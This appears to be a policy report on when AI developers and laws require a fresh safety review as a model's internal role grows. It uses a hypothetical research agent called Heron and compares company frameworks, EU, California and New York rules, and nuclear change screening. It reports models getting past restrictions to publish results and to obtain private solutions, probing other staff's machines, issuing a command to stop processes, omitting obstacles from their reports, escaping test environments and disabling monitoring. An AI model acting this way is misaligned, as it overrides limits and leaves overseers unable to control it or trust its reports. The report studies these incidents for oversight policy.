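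Version 2 has a category for AI self-improvement, which should be the most relevant for a research agent. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. According to the same summary, reaching High triggers only security controls, which make the model harder to steal but do little to stop it from damaging research from the inside. OpenAI requires safeguards during development, regardless of its deployment plans, only at the Critical level.

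In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released externally at High for self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, which is more than the summary suggests was required. OpenAI also found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Such omissions matter more in a research role than in chat, because colleagues who check an agent's work afterward often start from its report.

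OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers external models. It extends to internal ones in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents human oversight, a risk that California law also singles out. Under the framework, Heron's move would matter if the model might evade its monitors, but would matter less if the concern was that an employee might misuse Heron or that Heron might accidentally ruin a month of experiments.

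Google DeepMind ties internal review more directly to research ability. Its Frontier Safety Framework includes capability levels for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. In its September 2025 post on the framework, the company extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach those levels. This wouldn't cover a version of Heron below those levels, even if it received broad permissions, and the company would again have to decide what counts as large-scale.

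Anthropic's current policy relies on periodic Risk Reports, which can take internal models into account. The company has gone further at least once, reviewing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before opening it to internal use. The start of internal use is a good trigger because it has a date and comes before most of the risk. But that review was of a new model, and the same trigger would miss a later change in role. For example, it would not prompt a new review if Heron passed one as a coding assistant in March and received access to the training cluster in September.

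Reviewers assessing a model before internal use also have to predict how it will behave once people rely on it, which OpenAI had trouble doing in 2026.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when the company began using the model internally.

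OpenAI limited and monitored the model's internal use, but the model still behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing deployment evaluations hadn't captured. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, whereas this one often kept trying.

In one run, the model was working on a public benchmark, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish on GitHub, getting past restrictions meant to block outside access. The leaked result was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other participants had already seen it, and they used its method in later record-breaking entries, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same benchmark.

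In another run, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a safeguard blocked it, the model worked around it and explicitly said so in its comments to the user. Each step could have looked acceptable by itself. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time isn't designed to judge what a series of actions is leading to.

OpenAI then paused internal access and made four changes:

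- It turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this during long runs.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done and more control over it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed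 to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. The low severity rating seems fair given what happened, but it is more debatable for the second case because the model did nothing to prevent the damage.

OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

The replay is weaker evidence than a test on new situations, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. It also gives fewer trials than there are sessions. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because staff can't rebuild the surroundings exactly. Suppose staff replay 20 sessions and the model misbehaves again in 8. Only those 8 sessions test how well the monitor catches misbehaviour. OpenAI didn't publish the number of sessions, the share of actions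 caught or the length of the pause.

The company argues that the case supports gradual deployment. Because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything, it says, a developer should start small, watch closely and be ready to stop. This argument is partly persuasive. A rule requiring complete evaluation before any internal use would have delayed the use that exposed the failures, and the evaluation might not have found them.

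But OpenAI reassessed the model only after it had misbehaved. It was clear in advance that the company had built the model for much longer runs than earlier models, yet its evaluations suited shorter runs. A trigger based on run length would have called for longer tests before any employee used the model. Those tests might not have reproduced the GitHub incident, which depended on two conflicting instructions, but they would have had a fair chance of showing the persistence behind it.

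OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists longer interactions, realistic research workloads and different scaffolds among the areas where the company was still expanding its evaluations in December. It also reports a study of models that often reason about how a test will judge them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated their failure rate. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models for a research role, but they don't give a reliable failure rate for that role.

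### Rules after the Hugging Face incident

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working with reduced safeguards. They weren't doing practical work for the company, so this wasn't internal deployment in the usual sense. A rule requiring a fresh assessment at release or at the start of internal use would not have applied to them.

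In response, OpenAI began tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems in August and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

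On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is stricter than a check at the start, because "continuing" implies that a run already under way can lose its justification. But the accompanying guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

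The staged rules of 18 November fill part of the gap. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves between research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, frontier models train without live internet access. Once staff can connect them to Slack and internal code, OpenAI monitors in real time for attempts to bypass restrictions or send data where it shouldn't go, according to IT之家.

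The review between research and internal deployment counts as a re-assessment trigger, and it comes when a model's affordances increase sharply. If Heron's developer had the same rule, nobody could give Heron to staff based only on tests done in isolation. The rule has the same weakness here as for external products, because Heron could enter the internal stage as an assistant that summarises Slack messages and later start training runs without leaving that stage.

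### Approval for each research job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a rule that works at a finer scale. Every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identifier. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks that the identifier is still authorised. If a monitor or a researcher has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more for it.

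This check happens where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on the code of individual experiments, which researchers change all the time. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks for models running outside the system.

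A job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop it. In that time, 1,000 agents that each act every five seconds could take another 7,000 actions. Noticing a problem and deciding to intervene takes additional time, which may well be longer than the 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the stopping delay to zero. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has stopped jobs or how many alarms were false.

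For changes of role, the approval rule matters more than the speed. It gives the company a record of every agent job, which addresses the earlier objection that a product team might never report a change. Whether it also leads to a fresh assessment depends on how specific the safety cases are. Suppose Heron has an approved case for reading code and running experiments in a sandbox, and a researcher then lets it post on Slack. The check Raj describes shows whether the job is authorised, but not whether its current tools match those in the safety case.

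OpenAI could add that comparison fairly easily. Control Room could store the permissions and time limit from the safety case with the job's identifier, and refuse requests when the job exceeds them. Researchers would be annoyed if every small change needed a new approval, and some would probably ask for very broad permissions at the start. As a compromise, OpenAI could let them add low-risk tools freely but require approval for access to training code, monitoring software or the outside network.

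### Outside assessors and their access

All reviews so far are internal, so OpenAI decides whether its own safety case is good enough. In September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names the first four organisations. The table draws on a summary by thezvi, which quotes the terms at length.

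| Assessor | Main subject | Relevance to internal research use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Direct. One claim it will assess is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of monitors is under discussion | Partial. The first phase covers training |
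| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Could show that the tests neglect research work, but it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Indirect. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

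Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR story, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

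Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he isn't neutral, but he knows better than most what outside investigators need.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The company has a legitimate security concern, since its Slack presumably contains trade secrets and personal matters as well as safety discussions.

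How much the limits matter depends on what an assessor wants to learn. To learn whether a model tends to deceive its users, Apollo mainly needs the model, its records and enough computing power, and it will have at least some of each. To learn whether the model's role has changed, an assessor needs to know what staff have started using it for. That is more likely to be mentioned in a Slack thread than in a safety case, especially if nobody thought the change important enough to report. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessor could check, for example, whether anyone reopened an agent's safety case after giving it new permissions.

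### When gradual change becomes a new role

Even an assessor with full access would struggle to say when some changes happened. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. NPR reports that a recent account of Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development has added to concern about how close the leading companies are to building more powerful models autonomously.

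Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. They may count too much work as leading, although this bias would have to grow a great deal to explain the whole rise. Anthropic also introduced new models over those months, so better models probably account for part of the rise. Claude's share can also go up without people doing less, if staff lead as many projects as before and Claude leads extra ones that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

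Claude did some research in February and more in August, perhaps without anyone deciding to give it a new role. A hypothetical company with the same start and end points shows when a fresh safety assessment might have been triggered. Suppose the company runs 1,000 research projects at a time. An AI model called Heron leads 1% of them in February, and its share grows by the same factor each month. The company's experts have 520 hours a month to check the projects Heron leads.

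| Month | Share led by Heron | Projects led by Heron | Expert hours per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1% | 10 | 52 |
| March | 1.7% | 17 | 30 |
| April | 3.0% | 30 | 18 |
| May | 5.1% | 51 | 10 |
| June | 8.8% | 88 | 6 |
| July | 15% | 151 | 3 |
| August | 26% | 260 | 2 |

A rule requiring a new assessment whenever the share doubled within a month would never trigger one, because the share grows only about 72% each month. A 10% threshold would trigger one between June and July, but 10% is arbitrary, and staff could reasonably ask why 9% was safe.

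Expert hours are a better basis for choosing a date. Suppose the February assessment relied on an expert spending at least eight hours on each project. That stops being possible at 65 projects, or 6.5%, which Heron passes between May and June. From then on, Heron has less human oversight than the assessment assumed, even if its tools and permissions haven't changed. If the company hired more experts, or found a way to check the work faster without missing more errors, the date would be later.

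The kind of work can matter more than the amount. Heron could lead 200 charting and data-cleaning projects without much effect on safety. But if it leads a single project to redesign the software that monitors it, the earlier assessment no longer holds, because that assessment depended on people controlling the monitor. This could happen in March, when Heron's share is 1.7%.

By this standard, Claude's role at Anthropic may well have changed before August, but the 26% figure can't show when. To work that out, an outsider would need to know which projects Claude led, what it could alter in them and how closely people checked the results.

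## What the law treats as a new deployment or a new purpose

Lawmakers have begun to limit developers' discretion over when to reassess a model's safety. Most of their rules apply after specific events, such as a sale, a change of purpose or extensive use by staff, and a move to a new role may not count as any of these.

Suppose Heron's developer sells the model as a public chat assistant in Europe and the United States. In September, the company also begins using the same weights internally as a research agent that can edit training code and start experiments. Assume the model and the company are large enough for each law to cover them.

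### Purpose and modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are complete products, and general-purpose AI models, which can power many products. The heaviest duties on systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because of the field in which people use them. Annex III lists fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure.

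Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider sets this purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, made when the system is already on sale or in use. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose, so a change can be substantial even if the weights stay the same.

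Under Article 43, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements that a provider must complete before sale. Article 25 covers changes made by other companies. If a recruitment agency buys Heron as a general assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, the agency has given it a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's legal duties.

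This comes close to a re-assessment trigger for changes of role, but it depends on the field of use rather than on tools, permissions or supervision. Heron becomes high-risk when it ranks applicants, even if it has no tools and a person reads every answer, but not when it gets control of a training cluster, because Annex III doesn't list AI research.

The provider also writes the description of intended purpose against which later changes are judged. If the March documents described Heron as an assistant for any professional task, its developer could argue in September that research had always been part of the intended purpose. A narrower description would make the change easier to spot, but it would also give the developer more assessments to do.

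The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to a July 2026 National Law Review report, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the fields in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They don't depend on an intended purpose, because these models have many possible uses. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

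Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Heron's move uses no training compute, so any new duty has to come from the original provider's continuing obligations.

Those obligations already cover Heron because it is on the European market as a chat assistant. It is less clear whether they cover a model that the company never releases. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act would cover most such models once staff start using them. They rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use. A research agent with tools and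 access to company infrastructure is a system, so the model inside it would count as placed on the market.

They also expect the Act's exemption for scientific research to be narrow. It covers systems that a developer builds and uses solely for research, such as models for safety experiments. In their view, using AI to speed up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify.

A qualification in Recital 97 also weakens their argument. Under it, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim that research on an unreleased model fits this description. A regulator could reply that an agent writing the code for next year's product is essential to providing it, but the developer's reading isn't absurd.

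Location also matters, because "own use" means use in the EU. A research agent that works only for staff in San Francisco may never have entered service in the EU. The Act could therefore cover Heron's research work because Heron also has a public chat version, but not cover a stronger model that the company never releases.

### Trigger points and updates in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and has the most detailed rules on changes of use.

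Under Measure 1.2, a signatory conducts a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market and runs lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. The signatory chooses these points, which can depend on time, training compute, inference compute or affordances, among other things. The September move would require at least a quick test if Heron's developer had listed write access to training code as a trigger point, but might not if it had listed only dates and amounts of compute.

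Measure 7.6 depends less on the company's earlier choices. A signatory must update its Model Report under the same "materially undermined" test that OpenAI adopted in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Code's examples include new tools, more inference compute, and material changes in how people use the model or what systems it is part of. Heron's research role fits several of these examples.

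The Code also sets deadlines for updating the report. If a deliberate change to a model prompts the update and the company plans to offer the changed model on the market, it must finish the risk assessment and the update before doing so. In other cases, it has a reasonable time after learning of the grounds for the update. The stricter rule would cover Heron's overnight coding product if adding a terminal counts as changing the model. It wouldn't cover the research agent, because nothing new reaches the market, so Heron could spend October editing training code while its developer was still updating the report.

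The six-month update in OpenAI's framework and its three exceptions also follow the Code. But the Code's exception for unchanged models is narrower than OpenAI's, because the model's propensities and affordances must have stayed the same, as well as its capabilities. That exception wouldn't cover Heron, since write access to training code is a new affordance.

Another exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The newer model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on simple benchmarks for each risk. It must also have no known differences from the reference model, for example in affordances or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

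Suppose the developer uses Heron in its March role as the reference. In September, Heron gets the same benchmark scores because its weights haven't changed. But a sabotaged training run is a new scenario, and the new permissions could foreseeably increase risk, so the exception shouldn't apply. The developer might object that the Code compares models, and that Heron is necessarily as safe as itself, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a test that includes affordances.

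### Deployment and internal use in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Employees aren't third parties, so Heron's research role isn't a deployment.

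Deployment matters because a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys any new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Heron's weights are the same, so selling it as an overnight coding agent would probably require no new report either. However, a developer could decide that adding a terminal is a substantial modification. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 leaves that decision to each large developer, which must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require disclosure.

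SB 53 separately requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule in writing.

The most useful clause for Heron requires a large developer, under its framework, to review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. Because the decision triggers the review, the review should happen before the risk arises. If Heron's research work was extensive, staff would have to reopen the March assessment before that work began.

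Kwon and Casper object that SB 53 doesn't define "extensive". Ten thousand copies running experiments would presumably qualify, but a single copy that rewrites the monitoring software might not, even though it could do more damage. The clause could also apply only once. If half the company already used Heron to draft emails, the developer could say that it had decided on extensive internal use months earlier and that using Heron for research only continued that use.

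The definition of catastrophic risk narrows these duties further. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The possible causes include a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. None of these duties cover a research agent that accidentally ruins a month of experiments.

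SB 53 may matter most for changes of role because it makes a company's own framework enforceable. A California Legislature analysis describes a duty to write, implement and comply with the framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If Heron's developer had copied OpenAI's clause on changed deployment conditions, ignoring it could break the law as well as company policy. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vague clauses, which are harder to violate.

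Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California found the July attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Loss of control of a model, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

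In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This could bring an incident like the Hugging Face attack under the law, but it would do little about Heron, which finished its evaluation in March and was then given a different job.

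### New York and a federal proposal

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a January 2026 analysis, Kwon and Casper found that its provisions on deployment and internal use are nearly identical to California's, including the undefined word "extensively". Heron's move would have much the same result in New York, provided the developer builds, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state.

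The two laws differ more in what officials learn. New York requires large developers to register with a state office and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to watch. But registration doesn't show which models a company uses internally or what it uses them for. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. If a company moves a model to a new role without announcing it, the state may learn of the change only from an employee who reports it. California protects certain employees who report risks and requires companies to offer them an anonymous channel, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the New York act.

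The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would give officials much more information but leave a larger gap. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model unless they complied. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model used only internally. Officials would also have to know such a model existed before they could ask for it.

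The table compares the research role with the overnight coding product under the rules already adopted.

| Rules | Heron becomes an internal research agent | Heron becomes an overnight coding product |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | No new conformity assessment, since AI research isn't a listed field | None, unless someone gives it a high-risk purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report update within a reasonable time, if the change is material | Update before launch, if the new tools count as a change to the model |
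| California, SB 53 | No public report. Review of earlier assessments if the use is extensive, and periodic summaries to the state | Probably no new public report, since the weights are unchanged |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |

California's rule can require a review before internal research begins, but it has little effect on a new product that uses existing weights. The EU Code can require an assessment before that product launches, but it allows the research to start before an assessment. A developer that followed the stricter rule in each case would carry out a review before both the research and the product launch.

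### How changes stay below the threshold

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. First, it is unclear which internal uses they cover. Second, companies assess a system at fixed points, although staff keep changing it. Third, regulators know only what companies tell them.

Small changes can therefore add up without being reported, as in the earlier example of Heron's running time. The EU Code ties updates to events rather than dates, but that doesn't help if the company compares each change only with the one before it. A quarterly summary at least limits the delay to about three months.

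The third gap is in what regulators are told, and it makes the others hard to detect. California and New York receive summaries but not the underlying test results. The EU's AI Office receives detailed Model Reports for models on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models that stay inside a company, the office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Heron is better documented than those models because of its chat version, but the AI Office would learn of its research role only if the developer considered the change material.

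California has since partly addressed this concern. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state adopted two laws on outside auditors in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. If an audit covered internal systems, the auditor could compare Heron's permissions in September with those in the March assessment.

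Kwon and Casper set out two ways to define when duties begin, without endorsing either. A functional rule would depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on the system's work or whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure. A functional rule suits Heron's case well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A mechanical rule would use something easier to measure, such as the total computing power a model has used in internal work. That is harder to evade, but it may not reflect how risky the model is.

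Suppose a mechanical rule required a review after 10,000 hours of AI chip use, and each running copy of Heron used a twentieth of a chip. Ten thousand copies making charts would reach the limit in 20 hours, while one copy rewriting the monitoring software would take almost 23 years. A rule could combine a compute limit for heavy use with a short list of sensitive permissions that require a review however little computing the model does.

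### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Five months before the Hugging Face attack, a watchdog group called the Midas Project used SB 53 to challenge OpenAI's reading of its own framework. The group alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research (Fortune, 2026). The group said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

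Both sides could agree that the model counted as High, because OpenAI had already treated it that way, "activating the associated safeguards". They disagree about which safeguards those are. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and using monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards mainly address hostile users, whereas the Midas Project complained about harm from the model itself.

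OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report published with the model.

The relevant guideline in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework refers to large-scale internal deployment, not to long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading still has a sensible rationale, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This makes the absence of long-range autonomy harder to assume, though it doesn't prove the model could carry out a long harmful plan. Whether the guideline's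 own condition was met also depends on how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clarification was a "material modification" of its framework under SB 53. A developer that makes one must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define the term. OpenAI modified nothing if it was explaining what the clause had always meant, but if it added a condition, it arguably changed the framework through a document about one product. A company could do the same when a model changes role, by explaining on launch day that its clause on new deployment conditions had never covered longer running times.

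OpenAI disputes the Midas Project's allegation. Critics made a similar argument in July about the models that attacked Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that an "internally deployed model" appeared to have met OpenAI's criteria for Critical cyber capability, the level at which the framework requires safeguards before development can continue. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. This was also an interpretation of the framework by outside critics, not a finding.

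### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because an unfair competition claim can draw on violations of other laws.

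The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training, despite promising strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, it allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

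The complaint also describes other incidents, including one in which experimental agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. It alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has withheld details of the incidents, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious most of them were.

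Most of these allegations concern training and testing, but one concerns internal use. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's disclosure from October that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A safety assessment that relied on that monitoring would need review even if the agents' official role had not changed.

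OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In its complaint, however, the state accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" the investigation. International Business Times UK reported after the filing that no court had ruled on any of the claims.

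The state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The orders and the return of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

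Neither claim depends on when a model is "deployed", so this kind of suit could cover a change of role that SB 53 does not. Suppose Heron's developer tells the public that experts check all of its research agents' work, then lets Heron take on more projects than the experts can check. California could argue that the statement had become misleading without showing that Heron was a new model or that its internal use was extensive. The state would still have to find out that experts were no longer checking all of the work.

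## How to screen a change of role: methods from nuclear plants, medical devices and safety cases

Heron's developer has to decide whether the March assessment still covers the research agent before the agent starts work, whereas lawsuits come after the event. Nuclear operators and medical device makers have faced similar decisions for decades, because they constantly modify what they run or sell and can't refer every change to a regulator. Engineers who write safety cases use another method, recording what an argument assumes and watching for any assumption that fails.

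### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the procedures for running it and the accidents its owner has analysed. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the owner depart from that description without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change is minor enough. Under NRC guidance, the plant's staff first check that the rule applies, then screen the change and, if necessary, evaluate it.

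The current text of the rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, counts something as a change if it affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. The procedures in the report include assumed operator actions and response times, so an owner can need an evaluation without altering any equipment, for instance by giving operators longer to shut a valve. AI frameworks tend to miss this kind of change. If Heron's developer stops requiring a person to approve each command, that removes an assumed operator action, even though the software may be identical.

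The evaluation consists of eight questions. The right-hand column of the table gives a rough equivalent for an AI model.

| Would the change to the plant... | Rough equivalent for Heron |
|---|---|
| make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent? | Is a known harm, such as a deleted database, now more likely? |
| make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | Is a safeguard, such as a monitor, now more likely to fail? |
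| make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse? | Would a known harm do more damage? |
| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Would a failed safeguard let more damage through? |
| create the possibility of a different type of accident? | Is there a new kind of harm, such as a sabotaged training run? |
| create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result? | Could a safeguard fail in a new way, for example because the model edits it? |
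| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | Does the change breach or move a hard limit, such as the edge of a sandbox? |
| depart from the report's method of evaluation? | Has the developer changed how it measures safety? |

If any answer is yes, the owner must get a licence amendment before making the change. If every answer is no and the licence's technical specifications stay the same, the owner can go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. This means there is a record even when a change doesn't need approval, whereas a product team's decision under OpenAI's framework may leave no record.

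According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff concluded in 1997 that an owner has to use the same valid method to analyse the situations before and after a change. If Heron's testers replaced their intrusion tasks over the summer, they would have to run the March setup on the new tasks too, as OpenAI did with o3 when it replaced its hacking puzzles.

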